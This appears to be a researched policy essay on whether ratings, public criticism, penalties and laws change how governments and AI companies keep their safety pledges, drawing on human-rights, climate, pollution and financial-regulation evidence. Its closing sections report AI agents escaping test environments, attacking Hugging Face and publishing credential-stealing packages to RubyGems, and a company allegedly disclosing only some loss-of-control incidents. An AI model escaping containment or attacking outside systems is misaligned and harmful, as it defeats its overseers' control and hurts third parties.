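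When Fariss adjusted the data for such changes, countries that had ratified treaties had better records. That undermines the claim that treaties make abuse worse, but it doesn't show that they reduce it. According to The Journalist's Resource, his work leaves open whether the Convention against Torture improved behaviour, whether countries that already respected rights were more likely to join, or both. Simmons argued in *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009) that treaties help most in partly democratic countries, where people have reason to demand better rights and some freedom to do so. Averaging these countries with stable democracies and harsh dictatorships could hide the effect.

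Trackers of AI pledges could run into the same measurement problem. If incident reporting improves, a government that regulates AI well may appear to have more AI accidents than one that doesn't look for them.

### When public criticism works and when it backfires

Public criticism is less systematic than a rating, and its record is worse. *Sticks and Stones* (Hafner-Burton, 2008) examined 145 countries from 1975 to 2000. After journalists, campaigners or international organisations publicised their abuses, governments reduced some violations but continued or increased others. They were more likely to improve political rights, for example by holding elections, than to stop killings and torture. One reason is that governments are better able to fix some problems than others, since a leader can call an election but may not control every police station.

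Critics also tend to choose governments with serious abuses, which makes it hard to tell whether abuse continued because of the criticism or would have continued anyway. Even so, Hafner-Burton's result is a reason to track more than one indicator, because a government might improve on one and do worse on another.

The political scientists Amanda Murdie and David Davis used Reuters reports to record when human-rights organisations criticised a government. As OpenGlobalRights' *Shaming and blaming* explains, this criticism did not improve a government's record by itself, but it helped when the organisations also had a presence in the country or when other governments and groups joined in. However, organisations may find it easier to work in countries that are already opening up, so their presence could partly be a sign of improvement rather than a cause. Snyder (2019) is more sceptical, arguing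 that social science gives only tenuous support for a strategy based on shaming.

A government's response also depends on its relationship with the critic. Rochelle Terman and Erik Voeten found that governments in the Universal Periodic Review accept recommendations more readily from strategic partners. Accepting a recommendation is easy, though, so this is weak evidence that partners change policy. Terman argues elsewhere that people may take foreign criticism as an attack on their country's status. Leaders can then gain support by defying the critics, and may step up the criticised behaviour.

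### An experiment on broken climate pledges

Tingley and Tomz ran four survey experiments in the United States to see how voters would respond when other countries criticise their government (*The Effects of Naming and Shaming on Public Support for Compliance*, 2022). In the first, 2,884 adults read about a future in which their government had promised under the Paris Agreement to cut carbon emissions by 25 per cent. The researchers randomly varied how much the government did and whether other countries said it should be ashamed, then asked participants whether they approved of its actions.

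| What the government did | Approval without criticism | Approval with criticism |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17% | 16% |
| Cut emissions by 5 per cent | 64% | 42% |
| Cut emissions by 25 per cent, as promised | 73% | 70% |

Criticism made a large difference to public approval only when the government had done part of what it promised. Most people already disapproved of doing nothing, and most thought that keeping the promise was good enough. Without criticism, a government would gain 9 points of approval by making the full 25 per cent cut instead of a 5 per cent cut. It would gain about 30 points if foreign countries criticised it only when it fell short.

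A government could win back much of the lost approval by apologising and promising to do more, which cut the loss from 22 points to 8. Telling other countries not to meddle cut it only to 16. An apology is much easier than cutting emissions, but voters might not accept the same one twice. Whether the critics were American allies made no clear difference in the last experiment, though it did in the research on human rights.

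Because Tingley and Tomz assigned the criticism at random, they can be confident that it caused the change in approval. It is less clear whether such a change would affect policy. The researchers showed the criticism to half the participants, but many voters would never hear of it, and a politician might not change an energy policy over a temporary drop in approval. UC San Diego's *Naming and Shaming Can Be Effective* describes a survey of more than 800 people who attend climate summits, in which 57 per cent expected naming and shaming to have a substantial effect. Their opinion is informed, but many of them have devoted their careers to the process they were judging.

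### Whether AI summit pledges meet the conditions

The trafficking report and Doing Business both came out regularly, graded countries on a common scale, had a sponsor that mattered to the governments concerned, and covered things officials could change. Nobody has tested these features separately, so some may matter more than others. Government pledges from the AI summits mostly lack these features.

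No one grades all these pledges on a regular schedule. The gaps between summits have grown from six months to nine, then twelve, and now sixteen, so the meetings don't provide a dependable deadline. The G7 Research Group scores G7 members every year, but only on a sample of their G7 promises. A tracker could publish on the same date each year, whether or not there was a summit.

Most of the pledges have no common standard, which makes comparison harder. The Seoul promise to create or expand AI safety institutes is the best candidate for a ranking. A tracker could compare the institutes' budgets, technical staff, legal powers and published tests. It could also grade countries that didn't endorse the Seoul declaration, just as the State Department grades countries that haven't ratified the trafficking protocol.

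Finding a rater with enough influence would be the hardest part. A non-profit organisation has little to offer a government or withhold from it. The OECD has more standing with its members, but China and India are not among them. The United States could pressure smaller countries by grading them, but it opposes global AI governance, and no one has comparable influence over it. Investors may not help either. They generally wanted the cheaper, quicker rules that Doing Business rewarded, whereas an AI company choosing where to build a data centre might prefer a country with a weak safety institute.

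Officials control some of what they promised. A minister can fund an institute, hire testers or publish a list of the models they have examined, but can't deliver "sustainable and inclusive AI" alone. The simplest indicators would be the easiest to manipulate. A government could rename an existing office and claim to have founded an institute. A tracker relying on names would also miss Britain's institute, which replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its title in 2025. Counting published tests of new models would be a better measure, because an institute needs skilled staff and access to the models to run those tests.

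If the climate experiment is a guide, criticism would most influence a government that had opened an institute and then left it without enough money or staff. Voters would first have to hear about it, probably from domestic journalists, campaigners or members of parliament. A vague pledge makes the government harder to criticize, because it can say it has done everything it promised.

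## Whether tracking changed what companies did

Researchers know much more about how companies respond to scrutiny of their pollution than to scrutiny of their AI safety. Since 1987, American factories above a certain size have had to report their toxic chemical releases to the Environmental Protection Agency every year, so researchers can compare a company's releases before and after someone rated it. AI companies publish no comparable measure of how safely they work, so the evidence about them is mostly dates and documents.

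### How companies respond to a bad rating

In the early 1990s, KLD Research & Analytics, an American rating agency, began grading large companies for investors who cared how those companies behaved. KLD later expanded its coverage, and *How firms respond to being rated* (Chatterji and Toffel, 2010) used that expansion to study several hundred companies. The newly rated companies had not volunteered, so a selection effect is less likely to explain the results than in a voluntary scheme.

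Companies that got a poor first environmental rating later cut their toxic emissions more than companies with better ratings or none. Most of the difference came from heavily regulated industries and from companies that still had cheap ways to improve. Some of it may have been luck, because a company that gets a poor rating after an unusually dirty year will probably pollute less the next year anyway. Comparing it with unrated companies removes that problem only if some of them had an equally bad year.

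Chatterji, Levine and Toffel found in *How Well Do Social Ratings Actually Measure Corporate Social Responsibility?* that KLD's list of environmental "concerns" summarised a company's past record fairly well, but its list of "strengths" did not accurately predict pollution or legal violations. The credit that trackers give AI companies for joining forums or publishing principles could also fail to predict how those companies behave.

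Praise can lead companies to do less of what they were praised for. In *Do Favorable ESG Ratings Lead to More Socially Responsible Behavior?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2022), Ben Lewis and Chad Carlos describe how companies reacted when KLD began to label them as generous if they gave at least 1.5 per cent of their pre-tax profits to charity. KLD hoped the companies without the label would give more, but they didn't. Those with the label cut their giving by about a quarter, from above 2 per cent of profits to about 1.5. Lewis and Carlos suspect that managers feared shareholders would see the money as wasted. An AI company's investors might react the same way to praise for delaying a model, though nobody has tested this.

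Ratings can also affect companies that the rater leaves out. In 2015, Sharkey and Bromley showed that unrated manufacturers cut their toxic emissions as KLD rated more of their competitors, but only in highly regulated industries. If a rating leads unrated companies to improve too, comparing them with rated ones will understate its effect.

### An industry code without penalties

The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme had much in common with the Seoul commitments. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main American trade body, created it in October 1989. Public opinion of the industry had been falling for years, partly because an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people. Members had to adopt more than 100 management practices, but each company set its own targets. Companies assessed themselves every year and sent the association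 a report signed by the chief executive. No outsider had to check the report, and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether members cleaned up faster than other chemical companies. The study covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that one pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. So that large plants would not score worse merely because of their size, they estimated each plant's expected emissions from its size and line of business, then measured its performance as the gap between actual and expected emissions.

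The companies that joined Responsible Care were dirtier than similar companies to begin with, and they then improved more slowly than non-members. Members improved no faster after 1990 than before, while the rest of the industry sped up. Toxic emissions from the whole industry fell by nearly half over the period, which the association could have presented as proof that the program worked, even though its members' progress had not sped up.

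The evidence that membership made companies worse is weaker. When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, the gap between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant. That test depends heavily on companies that joined or left after 1990, and membership grew only from 130 to 160. Members may also have looked dirtier because they reported their emissions more carefully. However, there is no sign in the data that joining made a company improve faster.

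King and Lenox suggest that a shared code can act as a smoke screen. A careless company that joins can show critics that it follows accepted practice, which makes it harder for outsiders to tell careless members from careful ones. Non-members can't defend themselves this way, which might explain why they came under more pressure to improve. An AI company could use its signature on a summit pledge as the same kind of defense.

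The American nuclear industry's own safety body did better, according to a study by Joseph Rees that King and Lenox discuss. It could call on the government regulator, and twice gave the regulator its assessments of a member. In one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. The nuclear industry also had fewer companies and less competition, so the regulator's backing may not fully explain the difference.

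An industry representative told the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) that by 2002 the industry had replaced Responsible Care's old codes with a new management system and added a mandatory security programme with outside verification. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King writes that a federal government report credited his and Lenox's research with a direct role in improving the programme. The criticism may well have helped, but industry leaders had called the results disappointing by 1998, and the association was already moving towards outside verification when the study came out.

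### Compulsory disclosure in Britain

Since October 2013, companies incorporated in Britain and listed on a major stock exchange have had to publish their greenhouse gas emissions in their annual reports, but the rule did not require them to emit less. *The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance* (Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2021) compared the emissions of 24 of these companies from 2009 to 2018 with those of about a hundred companies listed in other EU countries. It used the figures for each industrial site in the EU carbon market's register. Independent verifiers check those figures, so a company could not improve its result just by changing how it wrote its annual report.

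The method compares changes in emissions rather than levels. Suppose the foreign companies' emissions fell from 100 to 95 while the British companies' fell from 100 to 87.4. The British companies' emissions would then be 8 per cent lower than if they had followed the foreign trend (87.4/95 = 0.92). Downar and colleagues found an effect of about that size, with no significant change in profit margins.

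Most of this information was already public. Anyone could look up a site's emissions in the register and trace the site to its owner, and more than two-thirds of the British companies already reported voluntarily to a climate disclosure project. The new rule put one total for the whole company in a document that investors read and directors had to approve. Directors could also be fined if they were reckless about its contents. Gathering scattered facts in one prominent place apparently had an effect of its own, which is encouraging for AI trackers because much of their work is the same kind of gathering.

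The exact size of the effect is uncertain. Downar and colleagues estimated 14 to 18 per cent in a 2020 draft, about twice the published figure. Jouvenot and Krueger (2019), in *Mandatory Corporate Carbon Disclosure*, estimated about 16 per cent for the same rule, but they used voluntary reports and outside estimates instead of verified figures. The British rule also introduced other environmental reporting duties, which may have contributed to the effect. A company could also lower its measured emissions by buying electricity instead of burning fuel on site.

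British companies had to disclose, so those that did were not a self-selected group. They also had to report in a common unit, which AI companies don't have.

### Safety frameworks around the February 2025 deadline

The twenty eventual Seoul signatories fall into four groups by when they first published a safety framework, which was due by 10 February 2025.

| First publication | Companies |
|---|---|
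| Before the Seoul summit | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind |
| Between the summit and January 2025 | Naver, Magic |
| Around the February 2025 deadline | Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Cohere, G42, Nvidia, xAI (draft) |
| None by December 2025, by METR's count | IBM, Samsung, Mistral AI, Inflection AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu.ai, MiniMax, 01.AI |

Anthropic and OpenAI published their first frameworks in 2023, so the Seoul pledge can't have caused them. Google DeepMind published its framework on 17 May 2024, four days before the summit opened, and may have timed it for the event. Seven of the twelve companies with frameworks published them around the deadline, so the deadline very likely played a part.

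New laws don't explain the timing nearly as well. The EU's duties for developers of general-purpose AI took effect in August 2025, and California passed its AI safety law that September. A company that cared only about those laws could have waited until the summer. Customers and staff may also have wanted a framework, but had no particular reason to want it in February.

The deadline's lasting effect may still have been small, because several of these companies would have needed a similar document under the laws within a year. The pledge may have brought publication forward by only about six months. Meta is a possible exception, because in July 2025 it refused to sign the EU's code of practice, the voluntary guide to complying with the new duties.

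The deadline also deserves more credit than the trackers for the new frameworks, most of which were already out when The Midas Project announced its grades nine days after the deadline. Companies might have expected someone to check whether they had published, but nobody has shown this.

Most of the frameworks published around the deadline had some substance, even though a company in a hurry could have published something almost empty. METR compared the contents of all twelve frameworks, including later revisions, in December 2025. Five of the seven companies that published around the deadline had set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, as had four of the five that published earlier. The proportions were the same for conditions under which a company would halt a deployment. The exceptions among the seven were Cohere and Nvidia, which both put more emphasis on risks in particular fields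 of use than on catastrophes. METR's comparison shows only whether a framework covers a topic, so a vague threshold counts as much as a precise one.

Criticism has had little effect on the companies that published nothing. According to the Future of Life Institute, Mistral and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu.ai), which both signed, still had no framework in June 2026, sixteen months after the deadline. DeepSeek and Alibaba, which never signed, had none either. Among the nine companies in the institute's index, five of the seven signatories have a framework and neither of the two non-signatories does. Different disclosure laws and customs in China would explain this pattern about as well as signing would, because all three Chinese companies lack a framework, including the one that signed.

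### xAI's late framework

On the day of the deadline, xAI published a draft that covered only future models. It promised a revised version within three months but had not published one when that period ended on 10 May 2025. The Midas Project pointed this out three days later. On 9 July, xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, and safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised the company that month. On 20 August, xAI published its final framework and a model card for Grok 4.

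xAI responded fourteen weeks after The Midas Project's criticism and about five weeks after the researchers'. But it had other reasons to act in the meantime. At the end of July it agreed to sign the safety chapter of the EU code, and the EU's new duties began on 2 August. It had also won a US Defense Department contract worth up to $200 million, and a government customer may ask for documents that ordinary users don't. The timing fits a response to the law at least as well as a response to the criticism, since xAI ignored the May complaint for months and then published less than three weeks after the EU's duties began.

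With the new documents, xAI had kept more of its promise to publish, but it had also lowered the standard it had to meet by dropping the draft's cyberattack thresholds. The documents didn't show that the company had become more careful. In 2026 the Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that xAI had no procedure linking a breach of its thresholds to a decision about releasing a model.

### Google and Gemini 2.5 Pro

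Google's case is more useful for judging the effect of criticism, because Google responded quickly and had already stated its plans. PauseAI, which campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI, lists many of the events in *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*. The table adds Google's later releases.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 March | Google lets anyone use Gemini 2.5 Pro for free, with no published safety tests |
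| 3 April | A Google manager explains that the model has no model card because the release is "experimental" |
| 9 April | Fortune reports that Google may have broken its promises |
| 16 April | Google publishes a short model card |
| 28 April | Google publishes a fuller version |
| 17 June | Google makes the model generally available |
| 29 August | Sixty British lawmakers accuse Google of breaking its commitments |
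| 18 November | Google releases Gemini 3 Pro with a model card |

*Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) reported critics' view that Google had broken promises to the US government and at the Seoul summit by not publishing the report. Google published the first model card a week later. In early April it had said it would publish the card once the model was generally available, which didn't happen until June, so press criticism probably brought the card forward by about two months. But Google had also begun selling access to a preview version in April, which gave it a separate reason to document the model.

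It is less clear whether Google broke the Seoul commitments. PauseAI argues that it did, citing the duties to assess risks before deployment and to explain how outsiders take part in the assessment. But Google said it had tested the model before releasing it, and the Seoul text sets no date for reporting the results. The "experimental" label is a poor excuse for the delay, because a model that anyone can use for free presents much the same risks whatever the company calls it.

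Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, reported on the lawmakers' letter, which PauseAI organised. The letter came four months after the fuller model card, so it can't have prompted the card's publication. But it did lead Google to disclose that it had given the model to Britain's AI Security Institute only after the public release. This was more serious than a late model card, because Google had agreed at Bletchley Park to let governments test new models before release.

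When Google released Gemini 3 Pro that November, it published a model card at launch and announced that it had given the British institute early access. If that is right, Google had changed what it did before release as well as what it published. The letter may have prompted these changes. But Google had also signed the EU's code of practice, in July, and the code calls for documentation by the time a model reaches the market. Google may also have treated a major launch more formally than an experimental one. Two models are too few to distinguish between these explanations, though the institute could at least confirm when it got access to each.

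### Changes in the Future of Life Institute's grades

Grading the same companies repeatedly is a rough test of whether they improve under scrutiny. The Future of Life Institute published three editions of its AI Safety Index between July 2025 and July 2026.

| Company | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Change over the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 | +0.02 |
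| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 | +0.18 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 | +0.25 |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 | +0.26 |
| xAI | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 | −0.58 |
| Average | 1.76 | 1.87 | 1.78 | +0.03 |

Four of the five companies improved, but none by as much as the 0.3 points between a C and a C+, and xAI's fall almost cancelled out their gains. Most of the improvement at OpenAI and Google DeepMind came before the winter edition, after which both scores fell slightly. If bad ratings affected AI companies as KLD's affected polluters, Meta and xAI should have improved most. Meta did improve most, but xAI's score fell.

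Even these small changes may not reflect what the companies did. The 2026 edition kept all 35 indicators from the winter edition and added two. Robert Trager of the University of Oxford joined the panel of reviewers, and others had joined or left since summer 2025. A new reviewer can change a grade by weighing the indicators differently. Reviewers may also expect more of companies as models become more capable, in which case a company would have to improve just to keep its grade.

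xAI's lower score has several possible causes. It failed to answer the institute's survey for the first time, which left reviewers with less evidence. It also got an F for current harms, where reviewers cited reports that people had used Grok to create sexual images of children and to undress people in photographs. Those reports concern conduct, and a company that produced better documents would still deserve a low grade for them. An average score does not show how much each of these contributed.

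Anthropic's grade is another reason not to read too much into a stable average. The company weakened its promise to pause development when it replaced its safety framework in February 2026. Reviewers criticised the change, but the company's overall score fell by only 0.01 points between the winter and summer editions.

Individual recommendations are easier to follow from one edition to the next. In summer 2025, OpenAI was the only company in the index that had published its full whistleblowing policy, and the institute urged Anthropic to publish its own. Anthropic had done so by summer 2026. The recommendation may have prompted this, but Anthropic also had to review its arrangements because a new California law protects whistleblowers at large AI developers. Google DeepMind and Meta shared details through the survey or published related policies, and the other five companies did less.

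### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Stanford CRFM's Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers on what they disclose about their models, from the data and labour used to build them to how people use them. The first edition, in October 2023, scored ten developers on 100 indicators, and they averaged 37. Seven months later, fourteen developers averaged 58 on the same indicators.

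| Company | October 2023 | May 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | +29 |
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | +50 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | +15 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | +7 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | +1 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | +6 |

The companies with the lowest scores improved most, as the polluters with poor ratings had, but these companies also had the most points they could easily gain. The Stanford researchers searched for public information for the first edition, then asked each developer to submit a report for the second and published those reports. Developers disclosed new information on an average of about 17 indicators in these reports, which accounts for much of the 21-point rise.

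This is the clearest case of a tracker changing what AI companies published. The companies supplied these answers because the researchers asked for them, whereas upcoming laws or customers might lead a company to disclose more in general. Asking companies for information also makes the trend harder to measure, because some of the rise may reflect information that the researchers missed in 2023.

Developers remained secretive about the copyright status of their training data, the people who labelled it and the effects of their models on users. Copyright holders were suing several of them, so an honest answer about copyright could have been expensive. A request from researchers was apparently enough to get developers to disclose facts that would do them little harm.

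The gains may not have lasted. The average fell to about 40 in the third edition, in December 2025, and Meta's score dropped from 60 to 31. The averages are not directly comparable, because the researchers had changed many of the indicators and added companies such as xAI, which scored 14. But companies had also become more secretive in ways that don't depend on the scoring. Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025 without the kind of detailed technical report it had published for earlier models. Stronger competition is a likely reason, because details about data and computing power can help rivals. IBM scored 95 in the third edition, so at least one large company evidently saw an advantage in openness. IBM sells mainly to businesses, which may ask more questions about a model than consumers do.

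### Changes in conduct

The best example of criticism quickly changing an AI company's behaviour came from journalists rather than a tracker. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had pressed departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise the company. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Within about a week, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised, and the company told former employees it would not enforce the ban on criticism or take back their shares.

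Little besides the news report explains the timing. No new law was about to take effect, and the practice had gone on for years. Pressure from staff probably mattered a great deal, but many employees were reacting to the same report. The reporters had documents showing exactly what OpenAI had done, so the company could not answer with a general statement about its values. Reversing the policy was also much easier than delaying a model.

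Meta is an example of how a company's conduct can differ from its written policy. In 2026, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers considered the quality of Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable, but they marked the company down for enforcing an agreement that stopped a former employee from criticising it.

Reviewers saw some progress in how companies test their models. Meta had carried out more internal and external evaluations, and OpenAI had taken the lead in risk assessment with a broader set of tests. Both changes matter more for safety than a new document, though the institute's information about them comes largely from the companies. Both companies also had commercial and legal reasons to test more, since their models had become more capable and the EU's code calls for such evaluations.

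Companies have not taken up more demanding tests like human uplift trials. In these trials, researchers measure whether participants given access to a model do better at a dangerous task, such as part of the work of making a biological weapon, than participants without it. The trials take much more time and money than publishing a policy. The institute has an indicator for them, and no company had run such a trial on the flagship model that the institute assessed in 2026.

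## Penalties, lost business and legal duties after non-compliance

A government that breaks its reporting duties under the Paris Agreement is likely to be offered help. If it neglects the rules on money laundering, foreign banks may be reluctant to deal with it, and if it breaks nuclear safeguards, it may face UN sanctions. AI summit pledges carry no such consequences, but parts of the Seoul commitments have become law in Europe and some American states, where companies that break these laws can now be taken to court or fined.

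### Help without penalties

A committee of twelve experts deals with non-compliance under the Paris Agreement, which requires the committee to be "non-adversarial and non-punitive". The committee opens a case if a government has no climate plan (NDC), fails to submit a required report, or skips the session where other governments question its progress. A government can also ask the committee for help. The committee needs a government's consent to take up serious and persistent inconsistencies in that government's reports. Governments can't lodge complaints against each other, and missing an emissions target doesn't trigger a case.

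The committee can talk to the government, put it in touch with bodies that provide money or technology, recommend an action plan, or publish findings of fact. One of its first cases concerned the Holy See, which joined the agreement in 2022 without an NDC and submitted one the following year. The committee may have sped up the submission, but a new member would probably have produced an NDC anyway.

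Help makes most sense when a government wants to comply but lacks money or skilled staff. A country that promised an AI safety institute but can't hire testers might benefit. A large AI company that has published no safety framework doesn't need help, since it could easily write one.

### Pressure from banks

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing, cannot fine a country either. Instead, it publishes a grey list and a blacklist. Countries on the grey list have agreed to fix their weaknesses under extra monitoring. The FATF asks governments to make their banks apply stricter checks to dealings with blacklisted countries and, in the worst cases, to restrict those dealings. Iran and North Korea have been on the blacklist for years, and Myanmar joined them in 2022.

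In *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, Julia Morse (2019) found that countries listed by the FATF were more likely to make terrorist financing a crime than similar unlisted countries. The effect was stronger in countries whose banks depended more on foreign banks. Morse attributes this to international banks treating the list as information about risk. They check transactions from a listed country more closely, charge more or move their business elsewhere, which gives the country's own banks a reason to press the government for reform.

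Thailand's experience fits this account. The FATF moved Thailand to a more serious category in February 2012, the country's new law on terrorist financing took effect a year later, and the FATF removed it from its lists in June 2013.

The FATF chooses countries with weak laws, which have more room to improve, so simply comparing them with unlisted countries would overstate the effect of listing. The selection procedure it adopted around 2010 reduces this problem. The FATF reviewed countries that had failed at least 10 of 16 important standards in an earlier evaluation, so a government's sudden interest in reform could not put its country on the list.

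Evidence is mixed on whether listing a country affects its capital flows. Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated for the International Monetary Fund in 2021 that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6 per cent of GDP, while Olga Balakina and colleagues found no clear effect of blacklisting on capital flows in a 2017 study. A government might still pass a law because its bankers fear losses, even if those losses never happen. As with the trafficking grades, a new law doesn't show that the crime became less common.

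Banks take the FATF seriously partly because their own regulators require extra checks on customers from high-risk countries. No regulator requires anything similar of an AI company's customers, lenders or insurers. A poor grade from an AI watchdog would have more commercial effect if, for example, governments refused to buy models from companies without a safety framework.

### Referral to the Security Council

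The UN Security Council can impose sanctions that every member state must apply. If the IAEA's board finds that a country has broken its nuclear safeguards agreement, it reports the country to the Council. It did this with North Korea in 1993 and Iran in 2006.

In May 1993 the Council urged North Korea to cooperate but imposed no sanctions, and China still abstained. Direct talks with the United States produced a deal in 1994 that froze North Korea's plutonium production for about eight years. After the deal collapsed, the IAEA board reported the country again in February 2003, and the Council again imposed no sanctions. It adopted them only after North Korea's first nuclear test in October 2006. North Korea had carried out five more tests by the end of 2017.

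The Council was quicker with Iran, imposing sanctions in December 2006 and adding to them until 2010. Iran still increased its centrifuges from a few hundred to about 19,000. It accepted strict limits in 2015, after American and European sanctions had cut its oil exports by roughly half and shut many of its banks out of international finance. Inspectors repeatedly confirmed that it was complying. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran began to exceed the limits a year later. UN sanctions returned in September 2025, three months after Israel and the United States had bombed Iranian nuclear sites.

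Iran had more to lose than North Korea because it depended on selling oil abroad. It also had a new president who had campaigned for a settlement, and the United States had agreed to let it keep some enrichment. The sanctions probably contributed to the 2015 deal, but the most damaging ones came from the United States and Europe, not the Council. Referring Iran to the Council gave those measures wider legitimacy but did not determine how Iran responded.

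A similar procedure would be hard to create for AI. The United States and China are home to most developers of the most advanced models, and both can veto any Security Council resolution.

### Which Seoul promises became law

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks. They can show compliance by following the voluntary code of practice. The European Commission has said its enforcement will focus on whether signatories follow the code, and that signatories can count on "increased trust", according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*.

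California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. According to the law firm O'Melveny, the law requires developers to publish a safety framework if they have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have yearly revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027 and follows much the same approach.

| | EU AI Act and code of practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
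|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Goes to the EU's AI Office; the public gets a summary where necessary | Published | Published |
| Risk thresholds | Signatories set them and must justify them | The company describes its own | The company describes its own |
| Holding back a dangerous model | Signatories proceed only if they judge the risks acceptable | Binding only if the company's framework promises it | Binding only if the company's framework promises it |
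| Serious incidents | Reported to the AI Office | Reported to the state's emergency agency, usually within 15 days | Reported to the state within 72 hours |
| Who enforces | The European Commission, through the AI Office | The state attorney general | The state attorney general, with a new office to oversee developers |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

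The two state laws turn the Seoul promise to publish a framework into a legal duty, and they also require companies to follow their frameworks. But each company still writes its own rules, so California can't penalise a company for releasing a model it considers too dangerous if the company never promised in its framework to hold such a model back.

The EU code goes further by naming four risks that signatories must always assess: cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It also generally calls for independent evaluators to take part, whereas the Seoul text lets a company state that no outsiders are involved. However, the public may see less evidence under the code than under the state laws. Mistral AI, for example, signed the code but had published no framework by June 2026, though it may have given one to the AI Office.

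The fines also differ greatly in size. A company with yearly revenue of $20 billion could owe the EU up to $600 million, which is 600 times California's maximum for one violation. However, developers generally have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the EU market before August 2025 into compliance, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026).

### Enforcement in Europe

The Commission has had the power to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate models, require changes, restrict sales and impose fines. A lawyer told The Next Web that refusing a request or giving misleading answers "is finable on its own".

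These powers may have influenced Anthropic before they took effect. The Commission had sought access to the company's Mythos model for months. According to IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, a Commission spokesperson said the Commission would "ensure" it received access, if needed, once the powers began in August. Anthropic agreed in June to provide it. But by then OpenAI had given the Commission access to a new model, so Anthropic may also have been responding to a competitor.

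In September, Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) described the first reported use of the powers, a set of information requests to selected developers. In October the Commission sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, had escaped from test environments and attacked outside organisations. The Commission plans to open formal investigations of both companies in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report summarised on 6 December in Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026). The Commission's spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

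The AI Act may not cover these incidents, because it exempts research and applies mainly to models on the EU market. In the most serious case, in July, about 700 OpenAI agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The model mainly responsible was an internal one that OpenAI never meant to release. But the attack also involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released on 9 July while the incident was under way. The Institute for Law & AI argues that the involvement of a released model gave OpenAI a stronger reason to report the incident in the EU.

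The definition of a "serious incident" is also open to interpretation. It covers deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights and serious harm to property or the environment, and "property" appears to mean physical objects. The Commission reads the definition to include serious cybersecurity breaches, but courts don't have to agree. OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face incident. According to the Institute for Law & AI, the company did not report a May incident in which its agents flooded the software registry RubyGems with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' passwords and keys. Even when facing a large fine, a company that reads the definition narrowly may report much less than one that reads it broadly.

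### California's lawsuit

In response to the Hugging Face attack, several US state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI on 4 August that it might have broken state and federal law, including consumer-protection statutes (*MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face*, 2026). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed the company on 30 September and sued it on 16 November.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and "failed to comply with its own internal policies". It relies on California's unfair-competition law and on public-nuisance law, which covers conduct that endangers a whole community. The Attorney General can therefore challenge a safety promise as a misleading business claim, even if the promise does not appear in a framework that SB 53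 requires.

According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 incidents. The state wants $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants. The total would be $400,000 if the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each defendant, but could be far higher if it counted every customer OpenAI misled. The state also wants the company to give up any profits from the alleged violations and change how it operates, which could cost much more.

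OpenAI told the Associated Press that the lawsuit singled it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). It also pointed to the safeguards it had strengthened and the reports it had published. The court has yet to decide whether the state's allegations are true.

Four days before Bonta sued, several advocacy groups used the same unfair-competition law to sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now develops the Grok models. They want the court to halt further development, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). That goes far beyond enforcing the companies' existing promises.

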